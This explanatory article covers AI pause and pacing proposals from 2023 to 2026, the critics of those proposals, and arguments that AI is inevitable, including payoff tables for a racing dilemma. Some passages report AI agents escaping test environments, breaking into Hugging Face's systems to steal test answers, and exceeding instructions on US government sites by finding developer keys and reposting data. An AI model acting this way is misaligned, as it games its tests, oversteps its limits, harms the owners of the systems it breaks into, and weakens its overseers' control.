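# Critical Researchers on AI Pauses and the Claim That AI Is Inevitable

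## The pause letters and the terms of the dispute

Since 2023, AI researchers, company executives and public figures have asked several times for AI development to stop or slow down. The best-known request is *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter from the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from new technology. FLI published it in March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released its language model GPT-4. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Training is the stage at which a model learns from data, and it requires a lot of computing power.

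The letter called for a public, verifiable halt by every key developer, and for governments to impose a moratorium if the companies could not arrange this quickly. Laboratories and independent experts would use the six months to write shared safety protocols, which outside auditors would check. The letter's longer-term demands were regulators dedicated to AI, tracking of large pools of computing power, watermarks on synthetic media, liability for harm that AI causes, and public money for safety research.

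On 31 March 2023, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) explained in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* that AI research in general could continue during the pause and that existing products could stay on the market. Only a very small number of developers were capable of training a model more powerful than GPT-4. The exact threshold was harder to define because "more powerful" has no agreed unit. FLI suggested using the total computation in a training run as a proxy, but did not give a figure.

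The Future of Life Institute (FLI) released the letter on 28 March, though it is dated 22 March. By the next morning it had more than 1,100 signatories, according to Kahn (2023) in Fortune. FLI counted 27,565 by early May, and the letter's page now shows 31,810. Some early signatures were false. The text had leaked onto social media before its release, and FLI said that people had maliciously added other people's names.

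The real signatories included Yoshua Bengio, who won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize; Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook; Elon Musk; the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak; the historian Yuval Noah Harari; and the economist Daron Acemoglu. Bengio and Russell advised the FLI staff who drafted the text, and the other signatories first saw it when FLI asked them to sign. The institute's list of prominent names includes the heads of two smaller AI companies, Stability AI and Conjecture, and three research scientists from DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, but not the chief executives of OpenAI, DeepMind or Anthropic.

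In the opening sentence, the signatories appealed to "extensive research" on the risks of AI. The supporting footnote cites *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell about the problems caused by ever-larger language models. The paper describes a language model as a "stochastic parrot", a system that joins words by probability, using patterns picked up from text, without understanding what they mean. The footnote also cites Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and Joseph Carlsmith's work on power-seeking AI, which belong to a quite different tradition.

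The four objected almost at once. In Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, Mitchell complained that nobody could tell what counted as more powerful than GPT-4, and that the letter's priorities suited the supporters of FLI, whose major donors included the Musk Foundation. On 31 March, *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* (Gebru, Bender and colleagues, 2023) argued that the pause campaign drew attention to hypothetical dangers and away from what AI companies were already doing.

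### The calls since 2023

No pause followed, and OpenAI announced GPT-5 in August 2025. The calls continued, with different requests and different people behind them.

- 30 May 2023: The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* consists of one sentence, in which the signatories ranked the risk of human extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. Goudarzi (2023), in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, put their number at more than 350. They included the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and they did not ask for a pause.
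- 22 October 2025: FLI published a statement against building superintelligence. The signatories wanted a prohibition until there was both "broad scientific consensus" that it could be done safely and strong public support. Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) picked out the AI pioneer Hinton, the Duke and Duchess of Sussex and the political strategist Steve Bannon from the list, which FLI now puts at 134,015 names.
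- 28 July 2026: Employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the means of slowing AI progress, should that become necessary. Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, gave the number at launch.
- 4 September 2026: In a letter on the site of the New York State Assembly (2026), the lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws urged the laboratories to set up a mutually agreed framework for pacing.
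- 8 September 2026: Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, announced that he had resigned from Anthropic. He accused the two companies of "gambling with our lives" and called on other staff to rethink their work, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported.
- 12 September 2026: Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called on the industry to improve its models more slowly so that work on their risks could keep up. Dario Amodei is the chief executive of Anthropic.
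- 29 September 2026: AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, with President Trump.
- 30 November 2026: Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, as The Next Web (November 2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic responded on 4 December with an essay on how to measure capability for that purpose.

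The companies' leaders, once marginal to the campaign, thus became central to it. Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta signed the July letter. After Amodei's September essay, Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all said publicly that they agreed with him (Samrat X and Sharma, 2026, *The men building AI want us to fear it*).

It is less clear how widely their staff share the view. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the blogger thezvi reproduced a count from the first evening that compared signatures on the July letter with staff numbers on LinkedIn. By that count, 9.8% of employees at Anthropic, 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google and DeepMind had signed. Senior people signed at a much higher rate.

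The July letter also came soon after two OpenAI models broke out of an internal test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to the test they were taking. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, linked the letter to alarm over that breach and to a longer-running worry that AI systems would soon design their own successors faster than people could follow.

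### What the terms mean

A pause is a temporary halt to training AI models above some level of capability or computing power. It is also called a moratorium, which is the 2023 letter's term for a halt that governments impose. Pacing, the term company leaders used in 2026, means deliberately slowing, but not stopping, models' gains in capability. In practice, it usually applies to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.

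The difference mattered to the people who signed. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the July signatories, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause". They wanted the option of slowing down later, with a third party to support it. thezvi thought the new word was one reason the letter drew so many signatures, since people could sign it without agreeing that it was time to slow down.

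The October 2025 statement is harder to classify because it sets conditions but no end date. One signatory, writing in Asia Times, contrasted it with the temporary pause proposed in 2023 and described it as a call for a global ban. Russell, who signed both, denied that it was a ban "or even a moratorium in the usual sense" and saw it as a requirement for adequate safety measures.

Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), written for FLI, defines it with a slightly lower threshold, as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. The Trump administration calls AI of every kind "Super Intelligence", as the law firm Arnold & Porter (November 2026) explained in *What's In A Name?*, so the White House accord follows neither definition.

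The inevitability claim is that AI will develop along roughly its present path whatever people choose. People make it in stronger and weaker forms. In January 2026 Amodei described humanity as entering a rite of passage "both turbulent and inevitable", in an essay that SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic CEO warns humanity may not be ready for advanced AI* (2026) later quoted. Eight months later he was asking the industry to slow down. A person can hold both views by believing that powerful AI will arrive regardless but that people can choose how fast.

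The strong form of the claim rests on technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and that society can only adapt to it. A more common position in the AI industry sounds similar but rests on competition. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described laboratories that may all see a need to slow down, though none can do so alone without falling behind. An enforceable agreement could in principle change those incentives, but a determinist would not expect it to make much difference.

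Existential risk is the risk of human extinction, or of a permanent loss of humanity's control over its future. It is often discussed alongside longtermism, the ethical view that improving the far future is a leading moral priority of our time, largely because so many people may live in it. The critics of the 2023 letter treat FLI as a longtermist organisation. However, a person can worry about existential risk without being a longtermist. Coxon put the chance that AI wipes out humanity within the next decade at more than 10%, and anyone who accepts that estimate has reason enough to worry for people alive today.

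Present harms are the damage AI systems already do. Gebru and colleagues named worker exploitation, data taken without consent, the spread of synthetic media and the concentration of power in a few hands. The Future of Life Institute listed some of the same harms in its answers to questions about the letter, added discrimination, weapons and environmental damage, and said it took them seriously. Both sides accept that these harms exist, but they disagree about how much weight to give them relative to the risk of catastrophe, and about whether discussing one distracts from the other.

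### The critical researchers

The four Stochastic Parrots authors belong to a loose group of scholars who study AI in terms of power, labour, rights and present harm, and who doubt the industry's claims about AI's future. They come from computer science, linguistics, law and the social sciences. Much of the group's early work measured bias. Joy Buolamwini and Gebru's *Gender Shades* (2018) tested three commercial programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph, and found error rates as high as 34.7% for darker-skinned women but no higher than 0.8% for lighter-skinned men. Mary Gray and Siddharth Suri's *Ghost Work* (2019) followed the low-paid workers who label data and screen content, and Kate Crawford's *Atlas of AI* (2021) examined the mines, warehouses and data centres on which the industry runs. Gebru and Mitchell also had direct experience of corporate power from leading Google's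 ethical AI team together. Gebru lost her job there in late 2020 in a dispute over the Stochastic Parrots paper (Google called her departure a resignation), and Google fired Mitchell a few months later. Gebru went on to found the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which published the four authors' reply to FLI.

### Three answers to the call for a pause

Supporters of a pause or of pacing think AI is advancing faster than anyone can make it safe, so companies and governments should control its speed. They disagree widely about how much to slow down and when to start. Their most familiar opponents, in industry and government, reply that slowing AI is impossible because someone will build it anyway, and that whoever holds back only gives the lead to a rival company or to China.

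The critical researchers think both camps are asking the wrong question, because asking how fast AI should develop assumes that it can only go in the direction the companies have taken. In their view, the companies chose that direction because it is profitable, and the public should be debating who makes such choices, who is harmed by them, and what the law should require of the firms that profit. The camps overlap. Acemoglu, an economist, signed both the 2023 letter and the 2025 statement. Samrat X and Sharma hold that the heads of the AI companies may be trying to fool the public about the danger, but that the danger may still be real.

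## The case for pausing or slowing AI

The argument for limiting AI development has kept much the same shape since 2023, although the heads of the leading AI companies now make a version of it themselves. It has four steps:

1. AI models are gaining capability faster than people are learning to check and control them.
2. Some failures of a sufficiently capable system would be permanent.
3. Competition prevents any one developer from slowing down very much on its own.
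4. Developers therefore need a limit that applies to all of them.

The claims about speed and competition are empirical, and events in 2026 bear on both. The claim about permanent failure is a forecast, which nobody can test directly without taking the risk. The conclusion also depends on two assumptions that supporters do not always state: that somebody could enforce a shared limit, which opponents deny, and that avoiding the danger is worth delaying the benefits of AI, which is a value judgement.

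### The evidence for the premises

Amodei wrote in September that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer of 2026, mainly because it was doing more of the work of building the next generation of AI. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement. In its full form, a model would build a better version of itself without human guidance, and that version would do the same.

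METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives some outside support for this. METR evaluates AI models independently of the companies, and Anthropic gave it access to internal data. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI's help with the research probably explained most of the speed-up. However, Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. Readers therefore have to take METR's judgement largely on trust, and METR acknowledged significant uncertainty about how to interpret what it saw.

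The claim requires both that AI progress is speeding up and that control is not improving as quickly. The best evidence for the second part comes from OpenAI, which upgraded its test security after the Hugging Face break-in. In September its agents escaped a secure environment again, and *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) reported that the upgrades were insufficient. Two failures at one company do not establish an industry-wide trend, though Amodei acknowledged similar, less severe incidents elsewhere, including at Anthropic.

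There is less evidence for permanent failure. Amodei worried that in six to twelve months, a swarm of AI agents more capable than those that attacked Hugging Face, but no better behaved, could take over the internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. That would be a disaster, but people could probably recover from it. Failure would be permanent if people could no longer correct a system or switch it off, and nobody knows how capable a system would have to be for that to happen.

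Some supporters treat this ignorance as a reason to stop. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compared AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog somewhere near the Grand Canyon. The driver doesn't know where the edge is, so slowing to 50 km/h is not enough. The comparison is persuasive only to someone who already believes that AI could escape human control.

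Much of the testimony about competition comes from the competing companies. Amodei said the leading US companies were rarely more than a few months apart. If so, a company that stopped for half a year could expect to lose its place. He may well be right, but it is also convenient for a company to believe that it would slow down if its rivals did. METR's redactions are slightly better evidence of competitive pressure, because Anthropic was willing to weaken a published safety assessment of itself to keep information from its rivals.

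Supporters also disagree about what the extra time is for. Amodei thought the 2023 call for a pause had made little sense because the models of the day were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones, just as experiments on bacteria would teach them little about human psychology. Current models can deceive and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers can study how such behaviour arises, and he thought even an extra year or two of this work could greatly reduce the risk. His objection to the 2023 proposal is fair if the pause was meant for laboratory research. It has less force against the rest of the letter, because setting up regulators and training auditors takes years and does not require a dangerous model.

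### Campaigners for a binding halt

Outside campaigners and many safety researchers want a mandatory halt. The 2023 letter called for one of at least six months. The October 2025 statement on superintelligence instead called for a prohibition that would not be lifted without public support and scientific consensus about safety.

The demand for public support goes beyond safety. Even if every expert were satisfied, the prohibition would stand until the public wanted the technology, so companies would no longer decide whether to build it. The scheme's weakness is that the signatories named no one to judge when the conditions had been met. Scientists have disagreed about the risks of advanced AI for years, so requiring consensus could make a conditional ban permanent.

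Dan Hendrycks made a more specific proposal at the New York Times' DealBook Summit on 18 November 2026. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, which organised the 2023 statement on extinction risk, and the moderator said he had been a safety adviser to several AI companies until hours before the panel. Constantin (2026) reported in *Dan Hendrycks calls for a pause on frontier AI* that Hendrycks called for an indefinite pause on the biggest training runs. He would exempt narrow systems such as voice models and AlphaFold, DeepMind's model for predicting protein shapes. Companies could keep selling access to their existing models while making them more reliable and secure and helping to patch critical infrastructure.

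Hendrycks used to favour narrow technical rules. He told the audience that the companies had blocked them for years, and so "we're going to need a more blunt intervention". His argument is more about politics than danger. A simple prohibition leaves lobbyists less to weaken, so even someone who thinks careful regulation would be better in theory has a reason to prefer it. Hendrycks also thought that the US midterm elections had shown how strongly voters felt about AI, and that politicians in Washington could now discuss a pause openly. Max Hodak, a co-founder of the brain-implant company Neuralink, replied on the same panel that enforcing a pause would take "an exhaustive surveillance state".

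### Amodei's plan for pacing

Company leaders who favour pacing accept most of the same premises but want to keep building. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, called stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable". He gave three reasons: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the technology has great benefits, and he believes developers can make it safe. He added that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise.

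His plan of September 2026 had three parts, which did not have to happen in strict order.

- **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier company would give a team of outside evaluators, such as METR, ongoing access similar to an employee's. The evaluators would check whether the company was keeping its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess training processes as well as finished models. Amodei cited a precedent in banking, where government supervisors sometimes work inside the banks they oversee.
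- **Coordination among democracies.** Frontier companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei warned that some useful agreements would be legally difficult and would need government support. Competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to hold back their products.
- **Global coordination.** The United States and other democracies would seek agreements with authoritarian governments, above all China's, while taking seriously the difficulty of verifying that the other side complied. The US would keep its export controls in the meantime.

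Anthropic could do only the first part on its own, and it committed to that at once. In September it planned to give evaluators from several organisations access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed tracking how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee the actions of AI agents, and how a company divides up its computing power. By the end of November Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators, though how independent such evaluators can be is a separate question.

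International cooperation on AI had a mixed start. President Trump met President Xi Jinping of China in late September and agreed to share information on AI dangers and coordinate on safety. But Trump afterwards told journalists the US was not going to be "putting on brakes" (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*).

In his November essay Amodei turned to law. He proposed federal legislation built on five principles: required risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier. The federal rules should mostly be a minimum that states could exceed. He also wanted existing liability law to stay in force, so that a company could not escape responsibility for harm just by complying with the new rules, in a passage that Mowshowitz (2026), in *On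 Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quoted with approval. (Zvi Mowshowitz is the blogger who writes as thezvi.)

The speed limit is the most novel of the five. Recursive self-improvement is a loop in which each new model helps build its successor, and the loop speeds up as the models get better at this work. Under Amodei's proposal, a company that trained a model that advanced the frontier would have to wait before using it in research on more capable models.

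While a new generation of AI takes months to build, a two-week wait changes little, especially since the company's researchers can keep using the previous model. If AI ever cut that time to days, the wait would become the main limit on the pace of development. A 14-day wait would then allow at most about 26 generations a year in which each model helps build the next, and a 60-day wait would allow six. The rule is therefore better seen as insurance against a sudden acceleration than as a way to slow AI down now.

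### OpenAI's limits and the perplexity yardstick

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman described keeping people in control as the reason both to continue building AI and to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They did not think alignment, meaning AI that reliably pursues the goals people intend, would be enough, because even a perfectly aligned system might be beyond human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding. Their position is more demanding than that of Amodei, who expects careful developers to be able to make the risks very small.

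Altman and Brockman proposed two principles. First, laboratories would agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed human ability, and could loosen them as safety methods and people's own abilities improved. Second, a developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. The first threshold would depend on whether people could still monitor what the models were doing. Constantin (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a laboratory that ignored the limit.

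The 2023 letter lacked a unit of measurement. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposed using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text.

During pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, a language model repeatedly predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text by assigning a probability to every possible token. The loss is the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. If the loss uses the natural logarithm, perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one quarter would have a perplexity of 4, as though it were guessing among four equally likely options. A perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1 and a loss of 0. Researchers measure perplexity on text the model did not see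 in training, so that it cannot score well from memory.

Pachocki chose this measure because, in his view, most other techniques in modern AI only harness an intelligence that comes from learning to predict a very large body of text. He also published OpenAI's own figures, although they would give competitors a clearer view of the company's position. KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026) gives the loss for GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, as about 0.99 on a set of OpenAI's internal source code, or a perplexity of about 2.7 if OpenAI uses natural logarithms.

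Under Pachocki's scheme, laboratories would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements. Each laboratory would commit not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor its models had reached a particular milestone. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) includes comments from a METR employee who was unsure that perplexity was exactly the right measure but thought it much better than computing power alone. Much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using computing power more efficiently, which a cap on computation would miss.

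Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied for the company on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's loss curve and offered to work on shared measures. He objected to using loss as a limit, arguing that loss misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game, and that limiting it would push laboratories towards more reinforcement learning.

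Reinforcement learning, the stage after pretraining in which developers reward a model for good results, teaches models skills such as solving scientific problems and writing code. Pretraining loss does not measure these gains. A company that had reached the agreed limit could therefore stop improving its pretraining, put the money into reinforcement learning, and release a much more capable model without breaking the agreement. Kaplan's objection seems strong enough to rule out loss as the only measure. Pachocki allowed for other measurements alongside it, and the two companies now have to work out what those would be. They would also need a common text to test on, since a loss measured on one company's private code is not directly comparable with a loss measured on other text.

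### What the companies have done

Both companies have also slowed down on their own. OpenAI first halted development in July 2026, after the attack on Hugging Face became public. In August, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that the company was pausing frontier training and moving resources to safety.

The second halt came in late September, within hours of OpenAI disclosing on Friday the 25th that it was reviewing several incidents from the summer in which its agents had gone beyond their instructions while searching US government websites. In one, agents found developer keys for retrieving data from the Department of Education. In another, they took public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere online. The company stopped training its latest models. Condon quoted its promise to resume "only when we are confident that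 we have additional safeguards", and its expectation that it would have to pause again. Altman and Brockman later attributed the halt to an agent's escape from a training environment, and wrote that it came "at a real competitive cost".

Anthropic's delay followed no such emergency. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the company had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei wanted time to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. Landymore (2026) reported in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* that the start moved from November to January.

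Anthropic also adopted a trial version of the speed limit. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model in research to make future models more capable. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reported that the wait could grow over time. Amodei acknowledged that 14 days was much shorter than the 60 he had called for.

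These episodes count against the strongest version of the claim about competition, that a company cannot slow down at all unless its rivals do. They fit a weaker version, that competition limits how long a company will delay. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race, which suggests he would find a delay of six months or a year very hard to accept. In each case the company also decided for itself when to stop and what would count as safe enough to start again. A shared limit would take at least part of that decision away from the company.

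Häggström thought the 14-day wait was so inadequate that it left him nearly speechless. As an optimistic case, he supposed that six more generations of Anthropic's Claude models would follow once self-improvement took off, before AI became powerful enough to be decisive. Six 14-day waits would add only 84 days. In his fog metaphor, he now put the speed Amodei was offering at 85 km/h.

### Pause supporters as critics of the industry

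Campaigners for a pause believe that AI development can be stopped, though accounts of this dispute often describe it as one between believers in an unstoppable superintelligence and sceptics of the industry. Asking for a halt assumes that one is possible, and the signatories of the 2023 letter argued explicitly that society had held back other dangerous technologies, such as human cloning. They also wrote that decisions about AI "must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders", a view the critical researchers share.

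Their complaints about particular companies are just as sharp. At the DealBook Summit, Hendrycks accused Anthropic of having no safety plan. He also complained that the frontier laboratories, apart from Google, put very few people on healthcare because their revenue comes from coding. The critics make a similar claim, that profit decides what gets built. Mowshowitz objected to Anthropic's "race to the top", Amodei's name for its strategy of staying near the front of the industry and drawing rivals towards better safety practices. Amodei concedes that being ahead also accelerates the field. Mowshowitz answered that Anthropic therefore also draws its rivals into a race to superintelligence, and that its safety practices are too weak to justify this.

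Amodei himself denies part of the inevitability claim. He wrote that how dangerous AI turns out to be depends largely on what its developers decide to do, and he rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster. Campaigners for a halt go further and think that people can also choose whether to build powerful AI at all.

Advocates of a pause still differ from the critical researchers over what the law should restrain. Hendrycks would stop the largest training runs but let companies keep selling their existing models. Most of the harms that the critics want regulated come from those models and from the labour and data that went into them, so this kind of pause would leave those harms in place.

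## The case that AI development cannot be stopped

A pause works only if somebody can enforce it, and many people in industry and government think nobody can. When they call AI inevitable, they may mean any of four things:

- Technology unfolds by its own logic, so someone will build powerful AI whatever anyone decides.
- Companies and countries compete, so each has a reason to carry on even if all of them would be better off stopping.
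- Knowledge of how to build AI has already spread too far for anyone to recall it.
- Enforcing a halt would cost too much liberty.

Only the claim that technology follows its own logic implies that AI is inevitable in the strict sense. The objection about liberty even presupposes that a halt is possible, though it would reduce liberty.

### Inevitability in the Senate hearings

US senators heard several of these claims together when they began to consider regulating AI. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, studied the six "Oversight of AI" hearings that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024, at which 21 witnesses gave 15 hours of testimony. She sorted the witnesses by the interests they represented, then used thematic analysis to look for shared ideas about AI that served the industry's interests, grouping passages of one to six lines into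 themes and writing memos on the ideas they revealed.

She found three. AI would bring enormous benefits, its development was unavoidable, and American companies were advancing American values by building it.

Leach's clearest example of the claim that AI is unavoidable comes from William Dally, the chief scientist of the chipmaker Nvidia. He told senators that "the AI genie is already out of the bottle", because the algorithms were public and anyone could send software around the world. Sam Altman never called AI inevitable outright, but Leach thought he assumed it was. He described two options for OpenAI, both of which involved building AI. It could give society time to adjust, or it could build a very powerful system in secret and release it all at once.

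Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the subcommittee, applied this thinking to a pause. At the second hearing he noted that some experts wanted one and said, "I don't think it's going to happen." He compared AI to a gold rush with no rules and few law enforcers. Two of the hearing's three witnesses, Bengio and Russell, had signed the pause letter.

Leach argued that belief in inevitability makes a legislator's job easier, because nobody has to write policy for a problem that can't be prevented. That seems a fair reading of Blumenthal's remark about the pause, but not of his whole position, since he and Senator Josh Hawley proposed a licensing body for advanced AI in September 2023. His gold rush comparison is also hard to reconcile with his conclusion. Gold rushes are lawless because nobody has made or enforced laws for them, and Blumenthal was one of the few people who could do that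 for AI.

The study is better evidence that these ideas were present than that industry planted them. Leach does not count how often each idea came up. Senator Cory Booker used the genie metaphor at the first hearing, before Dally used it at the third. Leach describes the witnesses as overwhelmingly from industry, but she lists only eight of the 21 simply as tech industry. Five more have partial or past ties to it, including Margaret Mitchell of the Stochastic Parrots paper.

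Leach also saw a contradiction in the industry's testimony, which presented AI as unstoppable but also so fragile that heavy regulation would stall it. Both claims can be true if AI is unstoppable worldwide and only the American lead is fragile. Dally did speak of preserving that lead, but this is an argument about competition and gives no reason to think that technology has a logic of its own.

### Technology with a logic of its own

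Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate all work, has published an unusually full defence of determinism. *The future of AI is already written*, by the company's founders Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), compares humanity to a stream that will reach the valley floor whatever barriers people put in its way.

The argument starts from the fact that inventions depend on earlier inventions. Nobody could make a telescope before people had learned to grind lenses. Once the prerequisites exist, the invention tends to follow quickly, and often several people arrive at it independently. Barnett and colleagues estimated from Nvidia's revenue that enough computing power to train a model like GPT-4 first became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 two years later. If this pattern is general, one inventor holding back makes little difference, because someone else would soon invent the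 same thing.

They accept that people have restrained some technologies. They think this happens when a good substitute exists, as with nuclear power, or when the advantages would take decades to arrive, as with human cloning. They expect AI to be different because it could in principle do any task, and because a country that refused it would quickly fall behind. They also think that AI that replaces workers will outcompete AI that assists them. Someone using a better vacuum still has to be in the room, whereas a thousand robots could clean a thousand rooms without any human cleaners.

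Luke Drago objected in *Technocalvinism* that nothing could prove this theory wrong, because if people forgo a technology, a determinist can always say that it must not have offered a decisive advantage. The objection is partly fair. Barnett and colleagues do give a criterion, a large and fast competitive advantage, which someone could in principle apply before knowing how a technology turned out. But they did not do this for cloning, and simply placed its payoff in the distant future. Jan Kulveit argued that humanity is not very good at coordinating now but could get better at it, and that a civilisation that acted deliberately could choose among the technologies open to it.

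The Mechanize argument does not rule out a pause, whatever the historical record shows. Barnett and colleagues allow that "delaying or regulating its use may be possible" and deny only that humanity can give up such a technology altogether. A six-month halt, or even a ten-year one, is consistent with that. They oppose delay because they expect full automation to bring medical cures and great wealth, and so want it sooner. That may be a good reason, but it is a judgement about what is desirable, and people who weigh the risks differently can reject it without disputing their account of how technology develops.

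Determinism can also be comforting. Miessler (2026), in *There Is Only One Technology*, wrote that AI became inevitable when someone first tied a chipped stone to a stick, and that he liked this view because it "takes the guilt and blame out" of the conversation. But even if somebody was always going to build powerful AI, the people who build it are still responsible for when they release it, how carefully they test it and whose work they use. The belief can also serve commercial interests. Barnett and colleagues end their essay by advertising for software engineers, and *Resisting Deterministic Thinking* points out that venture capitalists want to hear deterministic claims in sales pitches. It adds that critics of technology often think this way too.

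### Competition as a game

Politicians who resist a pause mostly talk about China. In September, Trump told reporters, "Whoever wins with AI wins" (ABC News, *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?*, 2026). Asked that month about calls for a pause, Vice President JD Vance said that China was engaged in a "long-term AI race" and that the United States had to stay ahead (IANS, *Vance questions AI firms' push for regulation*, 2026). Senator Rick Scott told a technology forum that China's government wanted to destroy the American way of life (Fortune, 2026). Company leaders reason similarly about China and about one another.

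The competition claim does not require anyone to be reckless or to misjudge the danger. A game with two players, A and B, which could be companies or countries, is enough to show this. Each chooses to slow down or to race without knowing what the other will do. The numbers are the value of each outcome to A and then to B.

| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

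If A expects B to slow, A gets 3 by slowing and 4 by racing. If A expects B to race, A gets 1 by slowing and 2 by racing. Racing is therefore better for A whatever B does, and the same reasoning applies to B. Both race and get 2 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had slowed. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

Trust alone would therefore not solve the problem. In this game, a player certain that its rival would slow down would still race, because it would get 4 by racing and 3 by slowing down. On the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*, Graylin called it "complete BS" that China would refuse to slow down if America did. He may be right about China, but under these payoffs America would still have an incentive to race. To escape the dilemma, the players have to change the payoffs.

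Suppose a government, or a treaty, imposes a penalty of 2 on anyone who races.

| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows** | 3, 3 | 1, 2 |
| **A races** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

If B slows, A now gets 3 by slowing and only 2 by racing. If B races, A gets 1 by slowing and 0 by racing. Slowing is now the better choice in both cases, so both players slow and get 3 each, and neither incurs the penalty. Any penalty larger than 1 would have the same effect, because a player gains only 1 by racing before the penalty is applied.

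This kind of inevitability therefore depends on the rules. The players have the same technology and ambitions in both tables, but adding a penalty reverses what they do. Blumenthal's gold rush corresponds to the table without the penalty. When a company says it cannot slow down because its rivals won't, it is describing a situation that a sufficiently broad and enforceable law could change.

A real race is harder to fix than this one, partly because some rivals may be outside the rules. Suppose the penalty applies to A but not to B. B races, as before. A still does better by slowing, since it gets 1 instead of 0, so A ends with 1 and B with 4. The law has slowed A as intended, but the result is the one that opponents of a pause fear. Without the law, A would have got 2. This may explain why a company can sincerely support a rule that binds everyone and oppose one that binds only its own country.

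Players can also cheat. A racer who might escape detection compares the gain of 1 with the penalty multiplied by the chance of getting caught. To deter cheating, that chance must be more than one in two if the penalty is 2, but only more than one in ten if the penalty is 10. A treaty with weak inspection would therefore need very heavy penalties, and it is hard to see who could impose those on the United States or China.

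The payoffs are uncertain too. A player who expected the dangers of racing to lower its payoff by more than 1 would slow down without any law, for the same reason that the penalty works, while a player who thought the danger was small would still see the original game. Much of the disagreement about whether AI can be stopped may therefore come from disagreement about how dangerous it is.

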